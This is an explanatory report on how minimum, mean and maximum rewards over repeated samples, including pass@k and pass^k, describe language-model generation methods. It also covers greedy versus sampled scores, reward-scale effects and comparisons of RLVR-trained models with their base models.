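# Minimum, mean and maximum reward over repeated samples, and what each says about a generation method

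## Repeated samples and the three statistics

A generation method is a model together with the decoding, guidance or training that determines its outputs. Most methods built on language models are random, so two runs on the same prompt give different answers, and one may be much better than the other. Evaluators therefore often run a method several times on each input, give each output a numerical score, called the reward, and report the minimum, mean and maximum. A higher reward is better, and it may come from automatic tests, a model trained to predict human preferences, or a person with a marking scheme. Two methods can have the same value for one of the three statistics and very different values for another, so it matters which property of the method each statistic estimates.

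### Why one input gives many rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The decoding procedure draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called the temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most probable token. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator whose starting value is called the seed, so changing the seed usually changes the output. At temperature 0 the procedure always takes the most probable token, so in theory the output never changes.

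In practice it does change. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to arithmetic on shared servers. Computers round when they add floating-point numbers, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and that order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. The small difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, which affects everything it writes afterwards.

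Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) traced one such case in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They study coding agents, models that repeatedly run commands and edit files until they signal that a task is finished. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, on a bug in the Django web framework, produced the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, one run turned to searching for a particular class and the other to checking the source code more widely. The first run looked in a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

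A method's environment can also vary. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, a second language model plays the customer, so the agent receives different wording on each trial even though the request and the database stay the same. Tools also add variation when their response times differ or their responses change from one day to the next.

A fixed method, input and scorer determine a distribution of rewards rather than a single reward. For tasks that end in success or failure, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes each task as having its own success probability, which is generally unknown but fixed for a given agent and grader. The outcome varies randomly between repetitions, while the probability stays the same. These probabilities can differ widely within one benchmark. *Evaluating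 Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, shows three programming problems on which a single sample passes the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

### Minimum, mean and maximum on one input

Suppose an evaluator draws n independent samples for one input, with rewards r₁, …, rₙ. The minimum is the smallest reward, the maximum is the largest, and the mean is the sum of the rewards divided by n. The mean estimates the expected reward of a single sample. The maximum estimates the expected reward of the best of n samples, and the minimum estimates the expected reward of the worst.

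A small invented example shows how far the three can come apart. Two methods each produce four outputs on the same input:

| Method | Rewards | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8125 | 0.9 |

Both methods have a maximum of 0.9, so a user who always takes four outputs and can tell which is best would have done equally well with either. Whether anyone can tell is a separate problem when the scorer is imperfect. B's mean is higher by 0.2375, which is roughly what a user who takes one output and keeps it stands to gain by using B. Judging by the minimums, A sometimes does badly on this input while B stays at a decent level, and the gap of 0.5 is the largest of the three.

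Each of these readers interprets their own column correctly but would be guessing about the rest. A minimum of 0.2 could come from one bad sample in four or from three. Four samples are also few, and B's fifth output might well score 0.2.

Real evaluations show the same pattern. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on professional work in real business software. In one comparison over three runs, Opus and Qwen had the same best score of 0.80, but Qwen scored 0.10 on another run. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. The evaluators reset the software to an identical state before every run, so a changed starting point cannot explain the variation in scores.

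### From one input to a benchmark

Evaluations with many inputs usually compute each statistic separately on each input, then average the results over the inputs. Evaluation software builds in this order. By default, Inspect, the framework documented in UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, reduces the repeated scores on each input to one score before computing metrics across inputs. LatticeFlow's *Per-sample Trials* gives an example in which five trials on the first input score 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, for a mean of 0.80. Two other inputs have means of 0.60 and 1.00, so the reported figure is the average of the three means, 0.80.

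Tools reduce repeated scores in different ways, which is easy to overlook. LatticeFlow offers minimum, mean and maximum. Inspect's built-in options include the mean and maximum but no minimum for graded rewards. The default in lm-evaluation-harness (*Scoring and Metrics*) is to keep only the first repeat's score, so the extra samples don't affect the result.

Taking the minimum or maximum over all inputs pooled together gives a quite different result. NVIDIA's *Aggregate Metrics* has an example with three tasks and four attempts at each. All four attempts succeed on the first task, none on the second, and two on the third.

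| Statistic | Over all 12 attempts pooled | Per task, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0.333 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.667 |

If every input has the same number of samples, the mean is the same whether we average the per-input means or pool all the samples. The minimum and maximum generally differ between the two methods. A single failure on any input makes the pooled minimum 0, and a single success makes the pooled maximum 1, so almost every method would get the same two numbers on a benchmark of several hundred tasks. Pooling also mixes variation between inputs with variation between samples for the same input. The lowest reward in the pool most likely comes from the hardest input, so we learn little from it about how much the method varies on a given input.

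### Rewards of 0 or 1

Many benchmarks record only whether an output succeeded, so the reward is 1 or 0. In this case, the three statistics have their own names. Let p be the probability that one sample succeeds on a given input, and let k be the number of samples in the group.

- The mean becomes **pass@1**, which equals p.
- The maximum of k samples is 1 if at least one succeeds. Its expected value is **pass@k** = 1 − (1 − p)^k, because k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k.
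- The minimum of k samples is 1 only if every one succeeds. Its expected value is **pass^k** = p^k, pronounced "pass hat k".

In Milletarì and Kundu's gloss, pass@k is about whether retries can rescue a task and pass^k about whether success is reproducible.

Pass@k in its present form comes from Chen and colleagues (2021). They credit an earlier version to Kulal and colleagues (2019), who generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. Chen and colleagues found that estimates from only k samples can be very noisy, so they drew 200 samples per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. They also interpreted pass@k as the result of picking the best of k samples with an oracle that already knows the tests. Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent needs to succeed consistently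 rather than on one attempt out of several. For graded rewards, Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, define max@k as the expected highest reward among k independent samples, which reduces to pass@k when rewards are 0 or 1. The expected lowest reward, min@k, reduces to pass^k in the same way.

The formulas hold for one input at a time. The three success probabilities that Chen and colleagues display make a good test:

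| p | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | above 0.999 | 0.349 |
| 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.845 | below 0.001 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 | below 0.001 |
| Average of the three | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.116 |

Averaging p first and putting 0.358 into the formulas would give a pass@10 of 0.988 and a pass^10 of almost zero. Both are badly wrong because the average doesn't show that one problem is nearly always solved and another almost never is, and ten attempts do little to change either.

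Two methods with similar mean rewards can differ in how often their minimum reward is a pass. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for agents that attempted 284 software-engineering tasks three times each. Sonnet 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code program, passed 31.63% of attempts on average, and Opus 4.6, running in a minimal program called mini-SWE-agent, passed 31.83%. That difference is well within the error margins of about three points. But Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code passed all three attempts on 14.4% of the tasks, while Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent did so on 21.1%.

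### Runs, seeds and objectives

Other quantities in the literature also go by "best" and "worst" and are easy to confuse with extremes over samples.

The maximum and minimum can also be taken over whole **runs**, where a run is a single pass through the benchmark with one sample per input. Bjarnason and colleagues made ten runs of the model Devstral-2 on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software bugs, using their own small agent program. The worst run solved 61.8% and the best 65.0%, with a mean of 63.5%. From the same attempts they computed a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. The best and worst runs are therefore about three points apart, while pass@5 and pass^5 are about 27 points apart. Good and bad luck on individual tasks mostly cancels over a run of 500, whereas pass@5 and pass^5 take the best and worst of five attempts on each task separately. The best run can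 never score higher than the average of the per-input maxima from the same attempts, because that average uses the best attempt on each input from any run. NVIDIA's output file includes both a maximum over pooled attempts and a maximum across whole repeats, under names that differ by a few words.

The seed mentioned above governs how a finished model samples its output, while a training seed governs random choices made during training, such as the model's starting weights or the order of the examples. Changing the training seed produces a different model, and each such model is a generation method with its own distribution of rewards on every input. If a developer trains five models and reports the best, the maximum is taken over methods rather than over samples from one method, and resampling from the released model will not show how the other four did. This concern is an old one in machine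 learning. Bjarnason and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Henderson and colleagues on the difficulty of reproducing baseline results in reinforcement learning.

"Worst-case reward" can also mean the lowest score across several **objectives**, rather than across samples. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) sets out to maximise worst-case reward in this sense. Its method scores text on several qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, and steers generation towards text whose weakest quality is as strong as possible. A single answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety has a worst-case reward of 0.3. This figure needs only one sample and does not show how the next answer would score. During generation, the method also draws several candidate passages and keeps the one with the best weighted score, so it uses both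 a best over samples and a worst over objectives.

### The number of samples

The expected value of the mean is the same for every number of samples n, although more samples make the estimate steadier. The expected maximum rises with n, because an extra sample can raise the maximum but never lower it. Similarly, the expected minimum falls with n, unless the reward never varies, in which case both extremes stay constant.

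To see the size of the effect, suppose method A's four rewards were its whole distribution on that input, each with probability one quarter. The expected values for groups of k fresh samples would be as follows.

| k | Expected minimum | Expected mean | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.431 | 0.575 | 0.719 |
| 4 | 0.308 | 0.575 | 0.823 |
| 8 | 0.231 | 0.575 | 0.879 |

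Method A is the same method in every row, so the difference between a maximum of 0.88 over eight samples and 0.72 over two is not evidence of a difference between methods. A maximum or minimum is almost impossible to interpret without k, the number of samples.

The effect also appears in measured results, and its size varies by model. Walder and Karkhanis trained two models in the ordinary way, to maximise the reward of single samples, and tested them on mathematics problems. Gemma 2 9B went from 22.2% at k = 1 to 42.6% at k = 16, while Llama 3.1 8B went from 51.2% to 56.8%. Llama's lead was therefore 29 points at k = 1 but only 14 points at k = 16.

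It helps to distinguish n, the number of samples the evaluator drew on each input, from k, the size of the group that the statistic describes. The maximum of all the samples drawn has k = n. When k is smaller than n, all n samples can contribute to a less noisy estimate. When k is larger than n, the figure is an extrapolation, and Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists in that case.

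## The mean: what one sample is worth

Most people who use a language model ask once and take the answer they get. The mean is the statistic that describes their situation, because it is the expected reward of a single sample. It needs no assumption about who or what would pick the best of several outputs.

### Why the mean is usually the steadiest statistic

Each of n samples has a weight of only 1/n in the mean. Suppose nine of ten samples score 0.8 and the tenth scores 0. Compared with all ten scoring 0.8, the mean drops by only 0.08, to 0.72, while the minimum drops from 0.8 to 0.

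The mean reward on one input is typically off by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the rewards on that input divided by √n, where n is the number of samples. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. With a standard deviation of 0.2, four samples give a standard error of 0.1 and sixteen give 0.05. The minimum and maximum usually need more samples to stabilize. If the rewards are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the mean of ten samples typically varies by 0.063 from one set of ten to the next, and the maximum by 0.117.

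If the reward has a ceiling, the maximum can vary less than the mean. When a method earns full marks half the time, the best of ten samples will have full marks 99.9% of the time. But any method that reaches the ceiling fairly often will also have a nearly constant maximum, so the maximum is little help in telling such methods apart.

When the reward is 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success probability, which is at most 0.5. The standard error of the mean on one input is therefore at most 0.25 with four samples and about 0.06 with 64. Averaging over many inputs reduces this error, but the choice of inputs adds its own uncertainty.

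### Different methods with the same mean

A method that always scores 0.5 has the same mean as one that scores 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The two are equally good for a user who takes one output and cares only about the long-run average. A user who draws four outputs and can recognise the best would expect 0.94 from the erratic method but only 0.5 from the steady one. The expected score of the worst of the four is 0.06 for the erratic method and 0.5 for the steady one.

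A method with a high mean can also fail disastrously on a few samples. A customer-service agent that scores 0.9 in 98 conversations out of 100, and 0 in the other two because it deletes the customer's records, has a mean of 0.882. A second agent that scores 0.88 every time has a slightly lower mean, but most businesses would prefer it. Part of the problem is the reward, which gives deleting a record the same 0 as a useless reply. If a deletion scored −10, the first agent's mean would be 0.682.

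A benchmark mean gives the value of one sample only for users whose inputs resemble the benchmark's mix, because high rewards on easy inputs can offset low rewards on hard ones. Suppose half the benchmark's inputs are easy and half are hard. One method scores 1.0 on the easy inputs and 0.2 on the hard ones, while another scores 0.7 and 0.5, so both average 0.6. For a user whose inputs are 80% easy, the first method averages 0.84 and the second 0.66. If 80% are hard, the averages are 0.36 and 0.54.

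### How the mean depends on the reward scale

An average gives a one-point gain the same weight anywhere on the scale. This is reasonable for the fraction of tasks solved, but much less clearly so for reward model scores.

Developers often train reward models on pairs of answers where a person has marked the better one. The usual Bradley-Terry method fits the rewards so that the difference between two answers' rewards determines the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Adding 5 to every reward on a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. This doesn't affect the difference between two methods' mean rewards on the same prompts, because the added constant cancels.

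It is harder to determine how much a point of reward is worth. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Bradley-Terry rewards do not automatically correspond to utilities, since a person may see little difference between a very good answer and one with a still higher score. The paper transforms the rewards so that they rise linearly up to a reference value and flatten quickly above it. The default reference value is the 85th percentile of rewards for the original model's outputs.

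A crude version of such a transformation is enough to reverse a comparison. In this invented case, rewards up to 2 stay as they are, and anything above 2 counts for a tenth:

| Method | Raw rewards | Raw mean | Flattened rewards | Flattened mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 1.90 | 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.02 | 1.855 |
| D | −1.0, 0.4, 3.0, 6.0 | 2.10 | −1.0, 0.4, 2.1, 2.4 | 0.975 |

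D has the higher mean on the raw scale and C has it on the flattened scale, even though both scales put all eight outputs in the same order. D's last output is the best of the eight on both scales, and its first is the worst. A reward model can therefore be excellent at ranking outputs while the average rewards it gives depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes the related point that learning the reward up to a monotonic (order-preserving) transformation is enough for improving responses by ranking them.

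Not every comparison can be reversed like this. If each method's rewards are sorted from lowest to highest and one method's reward is at least as high at every rank, that method keeps its higher mean on any scale that preserves the order. Method B in the earlier example meets this condition against method A (0.7 against 0.2, 0.8 against 0.5, 0.85 against 0.7, and a tie at 0.9). Between C and D, neither meets it, because D is worse at the bottom and better at the top.

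Rewards of 0 or 1 are also safe, because with only two values there are no relative distances to distort. But if a graded reward is converted to pass or fail, the comparison depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 1.5, C always passes and D passes half the time. With a pass mark of 2.5, C never passes and D still passes half the time.

Another option is to replace each reward with a win rate. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) warns that raw preference scores are not comparable across prompts, models or reward functions, and converts each score to the probability that a fresh output on the same prompt would score lower. Stretching the reward scale does not change this probability. To compare two methods, an evaluator can take the fresh output from the other method. D's outputs beat C's in 8 of the 16 possible pairings, so the two methods tie on this measure. However, a narrow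 win counts as much as a large one, so the win rate loses useful information if the size of the reward is meaningful.

Averaging maxima or minima over inputs makes comparisons between methods depend on the reward scale again. Suppose C's best output scores 1.9 on each of two inputs, and D's best scores 5.0 on the first and −0.5 on the second. D's average maximum is higher than C's on the raw scale, 2.25 to 1.9, but it is only 0.9 on the flattened scale. The method with the higher maximum on each input is the same on both scales. A change of scale can also reverse comparisons of max@k and min@k on a single input, because they are expected values over possible groups of samples.

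### Greedy scores and sampled averages

Many evaluations avoid repeated sampling by running the model once at temperature 0, which is known as greedy decoding. The score from this run is easily mistaken for the mean reward over repeated samples. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) rejects the idea that sampling is merely a softened form of greedy decoding. This report treats them as two different generation methods, of which greedy decoding almost always gives the same output for a given input.

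The effect is easiest to see when the answer is one token. If the correct answer has probability 0.6, greedy decoding scores 1 and the sampled mean is 0.6. If a wrong answer has probability 0.45 and the correct one 0.4, greedy decoding scores 0 and the sampled mean is 0.4. Greedy decoding beats the mean when the correct answer is the most probable one and does worse otherwise. This rule does not always hold for longer outputs, because choosing the most probable token at each step may not lead to the most common final answer.

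Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, measured the difference on seven benchmarks, in work that appeared at the NAACL conference in 2025. They sampled at temperature 1.0 without excluding any improbable tokens. They drew 128 samples per item on HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics), 32 on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 16 on the other four benchmarks, which include Arena-Hard (technical questions) and AlpacaEval 2 (general requests). Some of their results were as follows:

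| Benchmark | Model | Greedy | Sampled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| HumanEval | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Arena-Hard | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 23.7 | 16.1 |
| Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.5 | 18.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.8 | 29.2 |

Greedy decoding scored higher on most of the benchmarks, with AlpacaEval 2 the main exception. On HumanEval, sampling once per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct at these settings would have solved little more than half as many problems as greedy decoding. The decoding method also changed the order of two models on Arena-Hard. Qwen2-7B led by a negligible 0.2 points under greedy decoding, but Llama-3-8B led by 2.3 points under sampling. The 2.3-point lead is large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of less than a point for each model.

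A greedy answer can be far from typical of a model's samples. One GSM8K question asks how many of ten karate classes a boy can miss before the $60 fee works out at more than $10 per class. Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was 4, which is correct, but Song and colleagues found that 89% of the model's 128 sampled answers were wrong. The greedy answer also seems to have been lucky, because the solution reached 4 by subtracting a price of $6 per class from 10 classes.

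Their results include the gap between the best and worst run for each model and benchmark. This gap compares whole runs, so it does not measure how much the rewards vary on one input. The gaps also can't be compared across benchmarks, because the number of runs differs and the gap tends to widen with more runs. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap is about 3.5 standard deviations with 16 runs and about 5.2 with 128. Qwen2-7B on AlpacaEval 2 and Llama-3-8B on GSM8K had almost the same standard deviation between runs, 2.51 and 2.50 points, but the gaps were 8.6 points over 16 runs and 13.4 over 128.

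*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) has the same problem. It reports a gap of more than 20 points on the AIME24 competition problems, from 64 runs, and about five points on OlympiadBench, from 16 runs. AIME24 also has only 30 problems, so the score from a single run varies more by chance.

### What later studies have changed

Greedy decoding still beats sampling in some recent work. In *Entropy Regularization* (2026), it beat the average score of samples at temperature 0.8 by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 4.8 on the programming benchmark MBPP. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) found it consistently better than sampling on questions with a closed set of answers.

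But the size of the gap depends heavily on the model and the temperature. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, compared greedy and sampled accuracy for ten models, using three samples per item. These are four of the results on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test:

| Model | Greedy | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
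| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 47.8 | 39.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.0 | 60.0 | 58.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 61.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.0 | 63.7 | 66.7 | 60.0 |

The test used only 50 questions, all about business, so differences of a few points mean little, but Llama-3.1-8B's losses are far too large to dismiss for that reason. At temperature 1.3, most of its outputs ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. Song and colleagues sampled at 1.0, where Llama-3.1-8B had already lost 14 points and Qwen3-4B had lost none. Their large gaps therefore probably depend a good deal on the models and temperature they used.

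The gap often has the opposite sign for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Light-R1* (2025) observes that these models generally do better with sampling, and contrasts this with the older practice of greedy evaluation. The cause appears to be that a model that always takes the most probable token can get stuck in a repetitive loop and never reach an answer, while a random draw may break the loop. According to *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), the documentation of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 recommends temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 for this reason.

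Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, give the clearest comparison of sampled and greedy scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, averaged 53.6% over six mathematics benchmarks with four samples per problem at temperature 0.6, and 38.7% with greedy decoding. The comparison is not quite fair, because they cut greedy outputs off at 12,288 tokens and sampled outputs at 32,768. However, 22.5% of this model's greedy outputs on their training problems ended by repeating the same text verbatim, which a longer limit would not have fixed. For the versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B that they trained, the greedy and sampled averages differed by at most 1.7 points.

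Heavily compressing a model can have a similar effect. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with its weights stored in two bits each. Accuracy rose from 60.6% under greedy decoding to 65.0% at temperature 0.6, and the share of outputs with loops fell from 28.8% to 18.0%.

A greedy score can therefore be far above or below the sampled mean, and no standard correction converts one to the other. If users will run a model at temperature 0.6, the evaluator has to sample at 0.6. This takes more compute, because a single sample per item is noisy and the evaluator has to average over several. *Light-R1* reports that scores for the same model differed by over three points between runs with 16 or fewer responses per question, and it used 64 responses to reproduce published scores to within about one point.

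For some models the distinction makes little practical difference. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tests models on writing code that builds three-dimensional objects. It found no detectable difference between temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1.0 for Gemini 3 Flash or Pro, although with three seeds per setting it would have missed a small effect.

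## Why best-of-n maxima look alike when means differ

Two methods with clearly different means can have almost the same expected maximum, because the maximum depends mostly on a method's best outputs. This can happen when both methods reach the top of the reward scale, or when the method with the higher mean varies less.

### The distribution of the maximum

Let F(x) be the probability that one sample on a given input scores at most x. The best of k samples scores at most x only if all k do. If the samples are independent, this has probability F(x)^k.

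As k grows, most of the reward distribution has less and less effect on the best of k samples. If only 20% of a method's samples exceed a given reward, the best of four fails to exceed it with probability 0.8^4, or 41%, and the best of 16 with probability 0.8^16, or 2.8%. Replacing the lower 80% of the method's outputs with gibberish would therefore leave the best of 16 unchanged about 97% of the time, while the mean would fall sharply.

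Solving F(x)^k = 0.5 for x gives the median of the maximum of k samples. The median best of 4 is at the 84th percentile of single samples, the median best of 16 at the 96th, and the median best of 100 above the 99th.

When rewards are 0 or 1, F(0) is 1 − p, where p is the success probability, so F(0)^k is the (1 − p)^k term in the formula for pass@k.

### A ceiling on the reward

Suppose one method succeeds on an input 30% of the time and another 60% of the time.

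| k | Weaker method | Stronger method | Gap in points | Weaker method's failure rate divided by stronger's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 51.0% | 84.0% | 33.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 76.0% | 97.4% | 21.5 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 94.2% | 99.9% | 5.7 | 88 |
| 16 | 99.7% | above 99.9% | 0.3 | 7,700 |

By k = 16, both methods' success rates are so close to 100% that they are almost equal. But the weaker method fails on about one in 300 groups of 16 samples, and the stronger on about one in 2.3 million. Hardly any benchmark could measure the second rate, but a company that runs a task millions of times a day would notice the difference.

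The gap in points widens slightly before it narrows. The k-th sample helps only if it succeeds after all the earlier ones failed, which has probability p(1 − p)^(k−1). A second sample adds 21 points to the weaker method and 24 to the stronger, while a third adds 14.7 and 9.6. The second sample widens the gap whenever the two success probabilities add up to less than 1.

When successes are rare, the gap between two methods can keep growing until k is large. If the methods succeed 1% and 2% of the time, the gap grows from one percentage point at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 69, then shrinks. On very hard tasks, a larger k can therefore make a difference between two methods easier to see.

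The same holds for graded rewards with a maximum score, where p is the chance of reaching it. Inputs that neither method ever solves also add nothing to the gap on a benchmark. As k increases, each method's average pass@k approaches the share of inputs it has any chance of solving, and two methods can have the same share but very different mean rewards.

### A higher mean with less spread

Some rewards, such as reward model scores, have no obvious ceiling. If a method's rewards on an input are normally distributed, the expected maximum is

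mean + spread × c_k,

where c_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It grows slowly: c_4 is 1.03, c_13 is 1.67 and c_100 is 2.51. The expected minimum is the mean minus the same product.

Let method A have mean 0 and spread 1, and method B mean 0.5 and spread 0.7.

| k | A's expected maximum | B's expected maximum | A's expected minimum | B's expected minimum |
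|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.22 | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| 13 | 1.67 | 1.67 | −1.67 | −0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | −2.51 | −1.26 |

B has the higher expected maximum at k = 4, the two tie near k = 13, and A has the higher one at k = 100. An evaluator who looked only at the best of 13 would call the methods equal, although their expected minima differ by 1.0. For normal rewards, when the expected maxima tie, the expected minima differ by twice the difference in means.

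The maxima tie when c_k equals the difference in means divided by the difference in spreads, here 0.5/0.3. If B's spread were 0.9 instead of 0.7, c_k would have to reach 5, which takes about two million samples. A small difference in spread therefore can't cancel a sizeable difference in means at any realistic k. If the spreads are equal and there is no ceiling, B's maximum stays 0.5 above A's at every k.

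Real rewards are not exactly normal, and at large k the maximum depends more on the shape of the upper tail than on the standard deviation. Two methods with the same mean and standard deviation can have quite different maxima if one of them occasionally produces a sample with exceptionally high reward.

Developers can also make this trade on purpose. Walder and Karkhanis trained models to maximise the expected best of k samples instead of the average sample. Their toy example has a reward that rises as the output approaches 1 and drops to zero beyond it. With a fixed amount of randomness, the best policy for a larger k aims closer to the edge, because a few samples that go over cost little if another lands just short of it. The same trade appeared on mathematics problems when they trained the two models mentioned earlier for the best of 8 samples:

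| Model | Trained for | Solved at k = 1 | Solved at k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | single samples | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | best of 8 | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | single samples | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | best of 8 | 48.6% | 61.9% |

The models trained for single samples are slightly better for someone who needs one answer, but the others are five or six points better for someone who can check 16 answers.

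### Longer outputs and smaller gains

The spread of rewards can depend on the length of the outputs. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a simple model in which each output has m tokens, each token earns its own reward between 0 and 1, and the output's reward is the average. If the tokens are independent, high and low token rewards average out more in longer outputs, so the output rewards cluster more tightly around the method's mean, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√m.

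Best-of-n sampling therefore has little variation in reward to select from. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, one output beats the mean by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2mε²), where m is the length in tokens. For the best of n outputs to have a good chance of doing so, n must be at least roughly e^(2mε²), which grows exponentially with length. A gain of 0.1 requires at least about 7 samples at 100 tokens, 22,000 at 500, and 485 million at 1,000.

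Selecting at every token needs far fewer draws in this model. If each token's reward is 0 or 1 with an average of 0.5, keeping the better of two draws at each position raises the expected reward to 0.75 at any length. However, a scorer has to judge every token during generation, which can take too much compute to be practical with a large reward model.

Longer outputs can also increase the number of samples needed for two methods' maxima to tie. If A and B wrote outputs four times as long, with the same means and with spreads that shrank as in this model, the spreads would halve to 0.5 and 0.35, and the maxima would tie at about 1,400 samples instead of 13.

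The paper acknowledges that real text does not consist of independent tokens and that real rewards are almost certainly not additive, so these sample counts are not forecasts. In a long mathematical solution, one wrong step can decide the whole reward, and the spread between samples may not shrink with length. The model is a better fit for rewards based on qualities such as tone or readability, to which every part of the text contributes a little.

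### A trained model and its base on business tasks

Both causes of convergence matter for judging reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks sampled answers against known solutions or tests, and training makes successful answers more likely. The base model is the model before this training.

Milletarì and Kundu compared a base and a reinforcement-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B on 507 tasks from Thinkingbox, a benchmark of agents in business workflows. The trained version was better at single attempts in all five kinds of business:

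| Scenario | Tasks | Base pass@1 | Trained pass@1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 104 | 53.4% | 62.7% | 9.3 |
| Car insurance | 100 | 47.9% | 56.5% | 8.6 |
| Consulting | 101 | 45.7% | 54.5% | 8.8 |
| Retail | 98 | 64.0% | 67.9% | 3.9 |
| Bank support | 104 | 47.9% | 62.4% | 14.5 |

The average gain was about nine points, with a standard error of about one point in each scenario. But at pass@5, the 95% confidence interval for the overall difference included zero, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The trained version still had higher point estimates of pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

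Much of this happens because pass@k cannot exceed 100%. A task that the base version solves 30% of the time already has a pass@20 of 99.9%, so doubling that success rate adds almost nothing at k = 20. Another 35 tasks add nothing to the gap at any k because neither version solved them.

Milletarì and Kundu conclude that the training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. The averages don't show that the observed success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, although some of these changes are noise. The confidence interval at k = 20 includes zero, so the two versions may still differ slightly in either direction.

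### Base models that overtake trained ones

On a single success-or-failure input, the method with the higher success probability has the higher pass@k at every k, so the two methods' curves never cross. Curves averaged over a benchmark can cross if training helps on some inputs and hurts on others. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time, while the trained model always solves the first and never the second. The trained model's average pass@k is 50% at every k, while the base model's rises from 17.5% at k = 1 to 53% at k = 5 and 98% at k = 64.

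*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports crossings like this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In mathematics, the base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. Their reinforcement-trained versions led at k = 1, but the base models passed them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Some trained models were nearly 30 points ahead at k = 1 and still lost their lead.

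Yue and colleagues also found that after training, more problems had success rates near 1, but more also had a rate of exactly 0. The base model solved, at least once, almost all of the AIME24 competition problems that the trained model ever solved. During one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve.

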